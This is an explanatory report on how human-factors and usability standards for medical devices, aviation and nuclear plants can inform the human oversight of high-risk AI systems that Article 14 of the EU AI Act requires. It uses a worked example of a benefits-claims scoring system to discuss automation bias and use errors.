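# Human-factors standards as models for designing AI systems that people can oversee

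## What Article 14 requires of providers, and what human-factors standards are

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system, can understand its output, and can reject or correct that output or stop the system. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight for systems classed as high-risk, such as those that help to run medical devices, select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. It specifies what the design must achieve but leaves the method almost entirely open.

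Other industries have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Pilots supervise autopilots, operators supervise power stations and chemical plants from control rooms, and nurses supervise infusion pumps. The standards in those fields belong to human-factors engineering, also called usability engineering, which means designing equipment and tasks around what people can perceive, understand and do, and testing the result with them. The makers of AI systems can borrow a good deal from these standards. But the older standards mostly deal with machines whose failures produce visible signs, such as a dead sensor or a pressure reading out of range, whereas a system that has learned from data can be wrong without showing any sign of it.

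### The duty, and an agency that has to meet it

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Public authorities can be providers, according to the definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*. A deployer uses the system under its own authority and assigns human oversight to a person, the overseer. The Act also covers providers outside the Union if they place systems on the Union market (Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

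Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that scores 10,000 claims a week and recommends refusing some of them. Of these claims, 200 (2%) come from people who are ineligible, and the other 9,800 come from people who are entitled to the money. Five caseworkers oversee the system. If they reviewed every claim and split the work equally, each would have 2,000 claims a week, or a little over a minute per claim in a 37.5-hour week.

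This system is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human decision, but the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret this exemption narrowly. Mondaq (2026) reports that pointing an official to relevant data could count as preparatory, while a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" and falls outside the exemption. A recommendation to refuse a claim is a specific recommendation. The software company is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, and the agency is its deployer. If the agency had built the system itself, it would be both.

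Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* (online edition, text as of 27 July 2026) requires the provider to design the system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider therefore cannot ship an unreadable screen and leave the agency to train its staff around it. The paragraph gives no measure of "effectively".

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. Oversight is thus a last layer of protection and does not excuse a poor model. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the agency, the central risk is that an entitled family loses its income, and an obvious misuse is that a caseworker under pressure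 confirms fifty refusals in a row without opening them.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. Light measures might be enough if the agency's system only sorted the queue, but the same five caseworkers would need much stronger ones if it sent out refusals on its own and they looked at them afterwards. The provider can build measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build a screen that shows the claimant's documents beside the recommendation, and specify a daily limit on refusals per caseworker for the agency to apply. The provider must work out both kinds of measure before the system reaches the market.

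Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A caseworker might need to know that scores are unreliable for self-employed claimants, and to notice when refusals in one district double within a week.
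- (b) Remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.8 could mean an 80% probability that the claimant is ineligible, or merely a high place in a ranking, and a caseworker who confuses the two will decide wrongly.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal matters here because a refusal letter may already have gone out.
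- (e) Intervene, or interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the halted system causes no unacceptable harm. If pressing stop froze every payment, the agency's system would have no safe state.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. A caseworker may accept a wrong refusal because the system recommended it, or miss a problem in a claim because the system didn't flag it. The wording of point (b) is weak because it covers only awareness. On a narrow reading, a warning notice on the login screen would satisfy it. That reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1, because a caseworker who can define automation bias but still confirms everything is not overseeing the system effectively. Only a test with real users would reveal this failure.

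Deployers must give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*. VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, adds that deployers must suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Providers should not rely too heavily on overseers' training. Since 2026 the Act's general article on AI literacy has expressly not required anyone to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual, so an interface that only an expert can read is risky.

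Article 14 contains only one numerical requirement. Under paragraph 5, at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, subject to exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The Article sets no figure for workload, reaction time or the share of errors that overseers should catch.

### When the duty applies

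Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply to Annex III systems, including the agency's, from 2 December 2027, and to systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device, from 2 August 2028.

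The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system counts as already on the market from the date the provider first sold that type and model. If the company sells its claims system to one agency in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others and need not meet Article 14 until August 2030.

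### Three kinds of human-factors standard

Since Article 14 leaves the method open, a provider has to find one, and human-factors standards offer three rather different things.

Process rules prescribe steps and records. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, sets out a process that runs from describing the intended users to a final test with them. NUREG-0711, a review model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out what the Commission's staff should look for in a plant's human-factors programme, from task analysis to trials of a full crew in a simulated control room. Neither document specifies what the finished screen must look like. Process rules are therefore the easiest to carry over to a new technology, because a provider can follow the steps for a claims system as well as for an infusion pump. However, a company can follow every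 step diligently and still end up with a bad product, unless the final test is hard enough to expose its flaws.

Design rules specify properties of the finished equipment. Airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes, for example, require cockpit displays to present the information the crew needs clearly, and they reserve red for warnings that call for immediate action. An inspector can check such a rule by examining the equipment. But red is only useful because engineers and pilots have spent decades settling which conditions deserve it. Nobody has a comparable list of when an AI system's recommendation to refuse someone a benefit should carry a warning.

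Performance targets set a measurable level for the work itself. A familiar example is the limit on how many alarms one operator in a process plant should receive in a given period, which engineers can check against the plant's logs. Targets are hard to dispute, but people can easily game them, for example by switching off alarms that the plant needs. Targets also depend on the site. The provider of the claims system does not control how many caseworkers the agency employs, so it could only state a target and design the system so that an adequately staffed agency can meet it. The obvious target for the agency would be the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers catch, but neither Article 14 nor the older standards give a value for it.

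*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns against turning each point of Article 14 into a yes-or-no question, as if the article were a set of design rules. Such checklists are simple to apply, but they may miss the Act's broader aim of reducing risk. They also have no natural end, since one could keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of an oversight shift. It is also unclear how often anyone should repeat the check. These are good reasons to build on process rules and testing, and to add design rules and targets where someone has grounds for them.

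### What following a standard is worth in law

Article 14 does not require providers to follow a standard. A provider must show in its technical documentation that its system complies, but it can choose how to do so. A standard can, however, change who has to prove what.

Only harmonised standards have that effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, checks the result against the Act, and then publishes a reference in the Official Journal of the European Union. From then on, authorities presume that a system that complies with the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under this presumption of conformity, an authority that thinks the system falls short has the burden of proving it.

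Following the human-factors standards above does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 14, because the Commission did not request them for the AI Act and the Official Journal does not list them under it. Covering a similar subject is not enough. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not match those of the Act's article on quality management, and it requested a new standard. A presumption under one law also does not automatically apply under another. Lawmakers had to provide expressly for machinery manufacturers to rely on AI Act standards under the machinery rules for a transitional period.

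A provider that follows IEC 62366-1 for a claims system therefore gains evidence but no legal protection. That evidence may still be very useful. Providers do their own conformity assessments for Annex III systems outside biometrics, so the first outsider to examine their reasoning may be a market surveillance authority, after something has gone wrong. A dated record of who tested the interface, on which tasks and with what errors will then be more persuasive than a general assurance that a human stays in the loop.

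The missing standard affects some product manufacturers more directly. Certain product laws in Annex I let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk AI system keeps that option only if harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission itself can adopt) cover all the Act's requirements for such systems, including oversight.

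### Medical devices and aircraft

The sectors with the most developed human-factors practice stand in different relations to Article 14.

Medical devices fall under Section A of Annex I, so the AI Act applies to them directly, alongside the product law. Hogan Lovells points out that the Medical Device Regulation does not explicitly require human oversight. It does require manufacturers to reduce the risks of use error, meaning an act or omission by the user that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Usability engineering under IEC 62366-1 helps reduce these risks, but it only partly satisfies Article 14, because a doctor can use a diagnostic system exactly as its manufacturer intended and still act on a wrong output.

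The manufacturer follows the device law's procedure, and the same assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking AI-based devices largely out of the AI Act, but Parliament and Council left that out of their agreement of 7 May 2026. The agreement instead gives the Commission a narrower power to limit particular AI Act requirements where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027. Article 14 looks like a poor candidate for such a limit because the device law has no oversight requirement. The Commission could still accept the rules on use error as equivalent, but device makers would be unwise to plan on that.

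Civil aviation falls under Section B of Annex I, where only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rules under the Union's aviation law, and the lawmakers expect Section B laws to include corresponding requirements "in due course". The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same section, with new AI requirements to apply under the machinery law by 2 August 2028. The designer of a benefits screen is free to copy cockpit rules, which may be the richest source on how to keep people informed about automation, but only as models.

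### The draft European standard on oversight

The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, is drafting a standard for Article 14 called prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the document contains terms, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market.

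DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents openly. What follows is based only on the contents page, which lists topics but not the requirements under them. Much of it follows Article 14 point by point, with clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, on the transition to a safe state, on tools for interpretation, and on measures that the deployer carries out. Other headings would be familiar to a human-factors engineer: risk scenarios, reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The agency could use any of these, but they would place very different demands on its five caseworkers.

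The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing, so it appears to go further than the wording of Article 14(4)(b). Both clauses and the next topic start on page 21, so the two clauses fill a page at most, while remote biometric identification gets about three. A page is enough space to tell providers to test for automation bias, but hardly enough to explain how to choose participants, plant errors and judge the results. For that, providers will still need the older standards and the research behind them. No heading names a performance target.

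The standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the 21 October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 they adopted an exceptional package of measures, including a small drafting group for the six most delayed texts, aiming to have the standards by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Oversight was then still part of a larger draft that also covered logging and transparency.

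No outcome of the enquiry on prEN 18229-3 has been found. Since the enquiry closed, the Commission has published the reference to the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, which deals with quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that this standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness in how the remaining standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

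The company that sells the claims system will get a presumption of conformity from the oversight standard in time only if the committee finishes it, the Commission accepts it and its reference appears in the Official Journal before 2 December 2027. Until then, the company can use national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which offers practical recommendations from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor. The company cannot wait for the reference before starting design work, because user tests that reveal a bad interface are of little use once the product is finished.

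## The usability engineering process for medical devices, step by step

The company that sells the claims system needs a design method now, and IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, offers one in nine steps, followed by a hand-over of any remaining risk. The standard dates from 2015. An amendment, which the Slovenian standards body publishes with identical text (SIST, 2020), addressed 22 issues that experts had found but did not fundamentally change the process. According to IEC (2020), the text will stay the same until 2028.

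The standard covers usability only as far as it affects safety, so a manufacturer does not have to show that people enjoy using the device or work faster with it. The manufacturer keeps the results in a usability engineering file, which an assessor inspects to check compliance. If the manufacturer has followed the process, the standard presumes that the device is safe enough to use unless there is objective evidence to the contrary, such as reports received after the device goes on sale (SIST (2015)). This presumption does not apply under the AI Act.

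### Perceive, understand, act

*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a simple model of how a person works with a device. The user perceives information from the device, interprets it and decides what to do, and then acts on the controls. The device responds and gives feedback, and the cycle starts again. To find use errors, an analyst splits the work into small tasks and asks, for each one, whether the user could fail to notice information, misinterpret it, or take an action that is wrong or badly timed.

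Take an infusion pump that delivers a strong painkiller into a vein. The doctor has prescribed 5.0 millilitres an hour, and the pump ends up running at 50. There are several ways this could happen:

- Perceive: the decimal point is faint, the ward is dark, and the nurse doesn't notice that the display reads 50 instead of 5.0.
- Understand: the nurse reads the number correctly but takes it for a dose in milligrams, when it is a rate in millilitres per hour.
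- Act: the nurse presses the decimal key, but the key doesn't register.

These errors cause the same overdose but need different remedies. A larger decimal point, for example, would not help a nurse who has confused the units.

The FDA's example is a blood glucose meter, whose use it divides into seven tasks: inserting a test strip, pricking a finger, applying the blood, waiting, reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. The last three involve no contact with the device. Overseeing an AI system consists almost entirely of tasks like these. A caseworker reads a recommendation, interprets it and decides, and only then clicks a button. A tester who records only the clicks will miss most of the places where oversight can fail. The FDA recommends that manufacturers also ask users what they understood and interview them after the test.

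The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, reports changes to the definitions and the documentation section but says the central framework remains intact.

### From the intended users to the selected scenarios

The first step is to write the use specification (clause 5.1), a short description of what the device is for, who will use it, on which patients and under what conditions. To prepare it, the manufacturer studies the users, their tasks and the places where they will use the device, usually through observation and interviews. For the pump, the users might be intensive care nurses who work twelve-hour shifts and look after several pumps at once. Patients who use the pump at home would form a separate user group, because they know less and have nobody to ask. The 2020 amendment added social conditions to the description of the environment,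 such as stress, shift length, and whether people work alone or in a team. The manufacturer files the specification and can also use it in its risk analysis.

Next, the manufacturer identifies the interface features that affect safety and the use errors they could cause (clause 5.2). It starts from the use specification, an analysis of the user's tasks and a record of known problems with similar devices. For the pump, the relevant features include the keypad, the decimal point, the unit label and the start button. The FDA suggests looking for known problems in customer complaints, the experience of sales and training staff, and public databases such as MAUDE, its collection of reports on device problems. The manufacturer files the list of features and possible errors.

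Noh, Kim and colleagues give an example in *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring* (2026). Their device is a patch that anaesthetists stick on a patient's neck or groin to estimate how much blood the heart is pumping. The researchers reviewed reports from 2021 to 2023 in the MAUDE database on devices with the same product code, and used the problems they found to write nine scenarios with 49 tasks. The provider of a claims system has no such database. The nearest equivalents would be complaints to the agency, internal audits and, above all, refusals that claimants have overturned on appeal.

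In the third step (clause 5.3), the manufacturer lists hazards and hazardous situations. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. The painkiller in the pump is a hazard, and a patient connected to a pump running at ten times the prescribed rate is in a hazardous situation. The manufacturer bases the list on the features and errors it has already identified. The list is part of the risk analysis under ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, so it also belongs to the risk records.

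In the fourth step, the manufacturer turns the list into hazard-related use scenarios (clause 5.4), which describe sequences of user tasks that could lead to harm. To write them, it uses the sequences of events from the risk analysis and the severity of the harm. For the pump, one scenario might read: "At four in the morning a nurse replaces an empty syringe, means to set 5.0 millilitres an hour, sets 50, presses start and goes to another patient. The syringe holds 50 millilitres. It should last ten hours but is empty after one, and the patient stops breathing." The manufacturer files each scenario with its tasks in order. These scenarios generally exclude failures of the device itself. That is a serious gap for AI systems, which therefore need a different kind of risk analysis.

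The manufacturer then selects the scenarios for the final test (clause 5.5). It can choose all of them, a subset based on the severity of the potential harm, or a subset based on severity and other circumstances specific to the device and the manufacturer. It must file a summary of the selection scheme, the reasons for it and the results.

Engineers normally estimate a risk from how likely and how severe a harm is, but this choice leaves out likelihood. According to the annex to the standard, no validated technique can predict how likely a person is to make a particular use error. The FDA agrees and adds that many use errors are only discovered when use of the device is simulated. A manufacturer therefore can't leave the tenfold overdose out of the test by arguing that nurses rarely make that mistake. Noh and colleagues didn't have to make this choice because they tested all their hazard-related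 scenarios, paying special attention to tasks where an error could cause harm of level 3 or higher on a severity scale.

### From the interface specification to the final test

The interface specification (clause 5.6) turns the scenarios into testable requirements, along with measures to control the risks. An engineer can test "The pump refuses any rate above 10 millilitres an hour for this drug" by typing in 11, but "The display must be clear" is not testable. The specification can also cover the instructions and the training.

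The standard gives safe design first priority, followed by protective measures in the device or its manufacture, then information and training. A pump that reads the prescription from a barcode removes the need for typing. A pump with a rate limit still lets the nurse make a typing mistake but stops it from reaching the patient. A warning in the manual neither removes the typing nor blocks the mistake. According to the FDA, information and training are weak measures because labels may not be at hand when someone needs them and training relies on memory. A notice about automation bias, which might satisfy a narrow reading of Article 14(4)(b), belongs in this lowest category, so a provider that follows the standard would have to consider better options first.

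The evaluation plan (clause 5.7) sets out who will test what, when and by which method. It is based on the interface specification and the scenarios selected for the final test. During design, the manufacturer's own clinical staff can stand in for nurses. For the final test, the standard's example is a panel of practising intensive care nurses. The manufacturer must justify why the participants and the test environment are representative. It must also define correct use for each scenario in advance, so that it cannot see a nurse make a mistake and then decide that the mistake was acceptable.

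Design and formative evaluation then proceed together (clause 5.8). The manufacturer builds sketches or prototypes from the specification, tries them out on people, and changes them. This improves the interface, produces a record of what the manufacturer tried, and often reveals new use errors that send it back to the scenarios. Suppose two nurses testing an early prototype enter the rate correctly but walk away without pressing start, because they expected the pump to begin on its own. Nobody had listed that error, so the manufacturer adds a scenario and redesigns the start screen. Finding such problems at this stage also costs less than finding them in the final test. The FDA warns that if a manufacturer skips formative evaluation and then finds design flaws in the final test, that test has in effect become a formative evaluation. The manufacturer would have to correct the design and test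 again.

In the summative evaluation (clause 5.9), representative users work through the selected scenarios on the finished interface. The manufacturer must identify every use error and every difficulty, including close calls in which a user almost makes an error but recovers in time. If an error or difficulty could lead to a hazardous situation, the manufacturer must find its root cause, and should do so using both its own observations and the user's account. It then either improves the interface or documents why improvement is unnecessary or impracticable, and evaluates the remaining risk.

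Noh and colleagues ran such a test with 15 anaesthetists in a simulated operating room. Each performed 49 tasks, and the researchers report a success rate of 98.2%, or about 13 failures in 735 attempts. This rate counts a task as successful even if the user had a close call, and it gives every failure equal weight, though one failure on a dangerous task can matter more than twelve on harmless ones. The root causes of the errors are more informative than the rate. Some participants positioned the probe incorrectly, which the researchers attribute to habits from earlier devices and not to a complicated interface. But the FDA counts a device that conflicts with users' expectations as a source of hazards in its own right, so if many anaesthetists have the same habit, the manufacturer should design for it.

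### Handing over the risk that remains

ISO 14971 covers the decision about whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these steps, is acceptable. Usability engineering reduces the possibility of harmful use errors and supplies evidence for this decision, while risk management determines how much risk is acceptable and can weigh it against the device's benefit. In the pump example, the final test might show that one nurse still overrode the rate limit without reading the message. The manufacturer records the finding and its root cause, and whoever is responsible for the risk analysis must then use them to decide whether the pump can go on sale.

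Information also flows the other way. The amended standard diagrams six flows between the two processes, four of which are compulsory: the safety-related features of the interface, the hazards, the sequences of events that lead to hazardous situations, and the results of the summative evaluation. The provider of a claims system has no reason to use ISO 14971, but it can put the results into the risk management system that Article 9 of the AI Act requires for every high-risk AI system.

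### What each step contributes to Article 14(4)

The nine steps cover some letters of Article 14(4) better than others. They are strongest on interpreting the output and using the controls, which are ordinary interface problems, and weakest on the duty under (a) to detect anomalies, because the scenarios mostly leave out device failures. The last row covers the hand-over.

| Step | Letters of Article 14(4) | What the provider of the claims system gets from it |
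|---|---|---|
| Use specification (5.1) | (a), (c) | A description of what caseworkers already know about the system and about scores |
| Interface features and possible use errors (5.2) | (c), (d), (e) | A list of places where a caseworker could misread a score or miss the override or stop control |
| Hazards and hazardous situations (5.3) | (a), (e) | A list of harms, including those caused by stopping the system, which shows what a safe state has to prevent |
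| Hazard-related use scenarios (5.4) | (a) to (e) | At least one described way in which oversight could fail under each letter |
| Selection for the final test (5.5) | (a) to (e) | A written reason for any letter that the final test does not cover |
| Interface specification (5.6) | (c), (d), (e) | Testable requirements, such as a button that withdraws a refusal before the letter goes out |
| Evaluation plan (5.7) | (a) to (e) | A definition of correct use; under (b), this means catching a wrong recommendation, not defining automation bias |
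| Formative evaluation (5.8) | (b), (c), (d) | Early signs that caseworkers confirm recommendations without checking, misread them or can't undo them |
| Summative evaluation (5.9) | (a) to (e) | Dated evidence of what representative caseworkers did, and why they went wrong |
| Hand-over of residual risk | (a) | A list of remaining weaknesses that overseers need to know about |

### A use specification and a scenario for the benefits agency

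The company could write the use specification for its claims system like this:

- Purpose: the system scores new claims for a benefit and recommends refusing some of them. A caseworker makes every decision.
- People affected: claimants and their households, including self-employed people with irregular incomes and people who filled in the form in a second language.
- Overseers: caseworkers who know benefit law and have at least six months' experience. They have no training in statistics. Some have used an older program in which a flag meant that the claim definitely broke a rule.
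- Conditions of use: an open-plan office with frequent phone calls. Caseworkers decide alone, the backlog grows at the start of each month, and managers count decisions per day.
- Operation: the score runs from 0 to 1 and shows where a claim ranks among that week's claims. The system adds a recommendation to refuse only for the very highest scores. Once a caseworker refuses a claim, the letter goes out the same night.
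- Outside the intended use: refusing claims without a caseworker, and choosing people for fraud investigations.

The remark about the older program is included because of what happened to the anaesthetists. Caseworkers who have learned that a flag means a definite breach may treat a score the same way.

One hazard-related use scenario follows from this. On a busy Monday, a caseworker opens a claim that is missing a payslip. The system has made no recommendation, but it shows a score of 0.80 next to the claimant's name. The caseworker would normally write to ask for the payslip, but she takes the score to mean that the claimant is 80% likely to be ineligible, and she refuses the claim. The letter goes out that night, and a family entitled to the money can't pay its rent.

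The caseworker's mistake is large. Of the 10,000 claims that week, 2,000 have a score of 0.80 or higher, but only 200 of the 10,000 come from people who are ineligible. Even if all 200 were among the high-scoring claims, only one in ten of those would be ineligible. In the FDA's model, her error is entirely one of understanding, because she perceived the score correctly and pressed the button she meant to press. A log of her clicks would show an ordinary refusal, with no sign of the error.

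Following the standard's order of priority, the company could address this by removing the number and showing only "no recommendation, one document missing". It could block refusals until the claimant has had time to send the document. Explaining the score in the manual would come last. For the final test, the company would define correct use in this scenario as asking for the payslip.

Severity needs more thought here than for the pump. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and the amended usability standard gives the need for medical intervention as an example of a severity threshold. Losing a benefit fits neither well, although Article 14 expressly covers risks to fundamental rights. The company will have to write its own scale, perhaps from a short delay in payment to the loss of a home, and it should involve people who know how a wrong refusal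 affects a household.

### Misuse that the standard sets aside

IEC 62366-1 covers normal use, which includes both correct use and use error. Manufacturers can also use its process to identify the risks of abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them. Article 14(2) of the EU AI Act covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Providers that do only what the standard requires could therefore fail to address misuse that the Act covers.

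The gap is narrower than it looks, because IEC (2020) defines abnormal use strictly. The act or omission must be deliberate, violate normal use, and be beyond any further reasonable means of controlling the risk through the interface. The standard's examples are sabotage and reckless use. The caseworker who confirms fifty refusals without opening the claims acts deliberately and against the instructions, but the company could easily design a screen that blocks each refusal until she has opened the claim. As long as a reasonable change to the interface would help, the company has to treat her behaviour as a use error rather than abnormal use.

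Suppose the company makes that change, and she starts opening each claim for one second and then refusing it because she is under pressure to meet her daily target. At some point no reasonable change to the interface will stop her, and her behaviour will count as abnormal under the standard. It is still foreseeable, so Article 14(2) still applies.

The remaining measures lie outside the interface, and the standard notes that abnormal use does not relieve a manufacturer from considering them. Besides a daily limit on refusals, the company could give supervisors a report on refusals that took less than ten seconds. It should record these cases alongside its ordinary scenarios and include them in its risk management under the Act. The FDA asks manufacturers to evaluate foreseeable misuse as far as possible and to warn against it in the labelling. A warning alone is unlikely to have much effect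 on a caseworker with a target to meet.

### Overseers the provider cannot identify

The rest of the process depends on the user profile from the first step. It determines which errors are plausible, who takes part in the tests and what counts as a representative environment. Medical device makers can usually write one, even for a varied group. For example, nurses, elderly patients and parents of small children may all use a glucose meter, and the manufacturer can list these groups and test with each.

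The provider of a general office system may not be able to do that. If its program ranks documents of any kind, one customer might use it to sort job applications and another to sort requests for housing. One overseer might be an experienced recruiter and the other a temporary worker in his first week. The provider has no list of user groups, and a test with its own office staff would reveal little about either overseer.

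The Act helps when a customer changes the purpose of a program that the provider did not intend for high-risk uses, and the change makes it high-risk. Article 25 then makes the customer the provider, so the duty to design for oversight falls on the organisation that knows who the overseers are, although it may not be able to change the interface. A provider that advertises its program for recruitment, housing and benefits has a harder task, because it remains responsible for all three uses and needs a use specification for each. If it can't describe the overseers for one of them, it is safest to leave that use out of the intended purpose.

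A provider that wants to keep the market broad could define a minimum profile, for example someone who knows the subject but has no statistical training, test with people who barely meet it, and require deployers to appoint only overseers who do. It could also give deployers a blank use specification to complete before they start, and ask them to report any differences from the conditions it tested. Article 14(3) allows this division of work. Deployers will often discover only after buying the system that their overseers don't fit the profile, so the provider should publish the profile where customers can read it before they sign a contract.

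## Risk analysis when the system's output may itself be wrong

The usability process for medical devices is meant to find mistakes that people make with a working device. In the scenario of the missing payslip, the system ranked the claim as designed and the caseworker misread the score. But a caseworker can also read the screen correctly, follow a wrong recommendation, and refuse a family that is entitled to the money.

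AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a JAMA Health Forum study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The researchers linked 60 of them to 182 recall events, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalls reflect only errors that somebody noticed, so these figures don't show how often the devices were wrong.

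### Four cases and one definition

Suppose the claims system recommends refusing 250 claims in one week. Of these, 150 come from ineligible people and 100 from people who are entitled. The caseworkers accept 140 of the correct recommendations and 80 of the wrong ones.

| Case | Claims | Result | Use error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right, overseer accepts | 140 | Ineligible claimants get no money | No, this is correct use |
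| Output right, overseer rejects | 10 | Ineligible claimants get money | Yes |
| Output wrong, overseer accepts | 80 | Entitled families lose their income | Unclear |
| Output wrong, overseer rejects | 20 | Entitled families get their money | No, oversight has worked |

The caseworker's ten rejections of the system's recommendations are use errors because they lead to a result that the manufacturer did not intend. A rejection is still a use error if she made it deliberately after misjudging a point of benefit law, because IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2015) counts an intended but erroneous action as a use error unless it is abnormal use.

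The 80 wrongful refusals are harder to classify. On a literal reading they are use errors too, because neither the company nor the caseworker wanted an entitled family to lose its income, and a user can make a use error without knowing it. However, a note to the definition excludes unexpected results caused by a device malfunction. If a false recommendation is a malfunction, the 80 refusals are not use errors, and they also fall outside the hazard-related use scenarios, which exclude device failures unless a use error caused them.

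A false recommendation may not count as a malfunction, though. The company may have stated in its documentation that about 40% of the system's recommendations to refuse will be wrong, and a system that performs as specified has not malfunctioned in the usual engineering sense. Both teams can therefore leave the 80 refusals out of their analysis. The usability team leaves them to the engineers who built the model, and the engineers reply that the model meets its accuracy target and that a person checks every recommendation. The usability file would then record ten errors, all in the claimants' favour, and none of the 80 that each cost a family its income.

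The 2007 edition of IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* did not apply to clinical decisions about the use of a device. The scope clause of the 2015 edition no longer contains that exclusion, but the definitions still suit a machine that a person operates better than one whose advice a person judges.

The company can close most of the gap itself by writing down that the intended result is a correct decision on the claim and that the caseworker's tasks include checking the claimant's documents. Skipping the check is then a "lack of user action" and falls within the definition. The company should not put the check only in the manual, because the standard lists intentional disregard of safety information as an example of abnormal use, and a company that wanted to avoid responsibility for the 80 refusals could try to classify them that way.

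This solution doesn't cover a caseworker who makes the required check and finds nothing wrong because the file contains no sign of the error. The risk analysis should record such claims as errors that oversight cannot catch. The same problem occurs in medicine, where an FDA discussion paper of August 2026 acknowledges that some users of generative AI devices may be unable to identify incorrect outputs and may rely on them to their detriment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

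### Problems that a better screen does not solve

Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, raised a broader version of this complaint. They were studying a monitor that would automatically control a patient's blood pressure and muscle relaxation through an infusion pump, and asked how the medical usability standards address automation failures and clinician overrides. They concluded that the standards focus on the user interface, where rules are easy to write, and may lead designers to neglect harder problems.

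One of their examples is a portable device that runs out of battery because the user disregarded a warning symbol. The guidance that accompanies the standard attributes this to a symbol that did not attract enough attention. But the user may have seen so many needless warnings that they now ignore them all, in which case a more conspicuous symbol could make matters worse. The company would make the same mistake if it responded to careless confirmations by printing its recommendations in larger type.

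People also adapt to automation over time. Someone who uses a very reliable aid may come to depend on it and miss dangers they would have handled properly without it. Strigini and Gadala cite a review suggesting that a subset of such effects influenced as many as 6 to 11% of decisions made with medical devices.

Telling users more about the system, as Article 14(4)(a) seems to require, can backfire. Good explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, and users who know how often a device is right may start to accept its output at that rate. If the caseworkers learned that 60% of the recommendations were right and accepted 60% of them at random, they would decide 130 of the 250 claims correctly (90 justified refusals and 40 justified payments). Accepting everything would give 150 correct decisions. Random acceptance would refuse fewer entitled families, 60 instead of 100, but it would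 not be oversight because the caseworkers would be choosing by chance.

They also found a gap much like the one in the definition of use error. The alarm standard for medical equipment defines an alarm condition as a state in which the alarm system has determined that a hazard exists or may exist. Read literally, this excludes hazards that the system misses, although a note to the definition mentions such misses.

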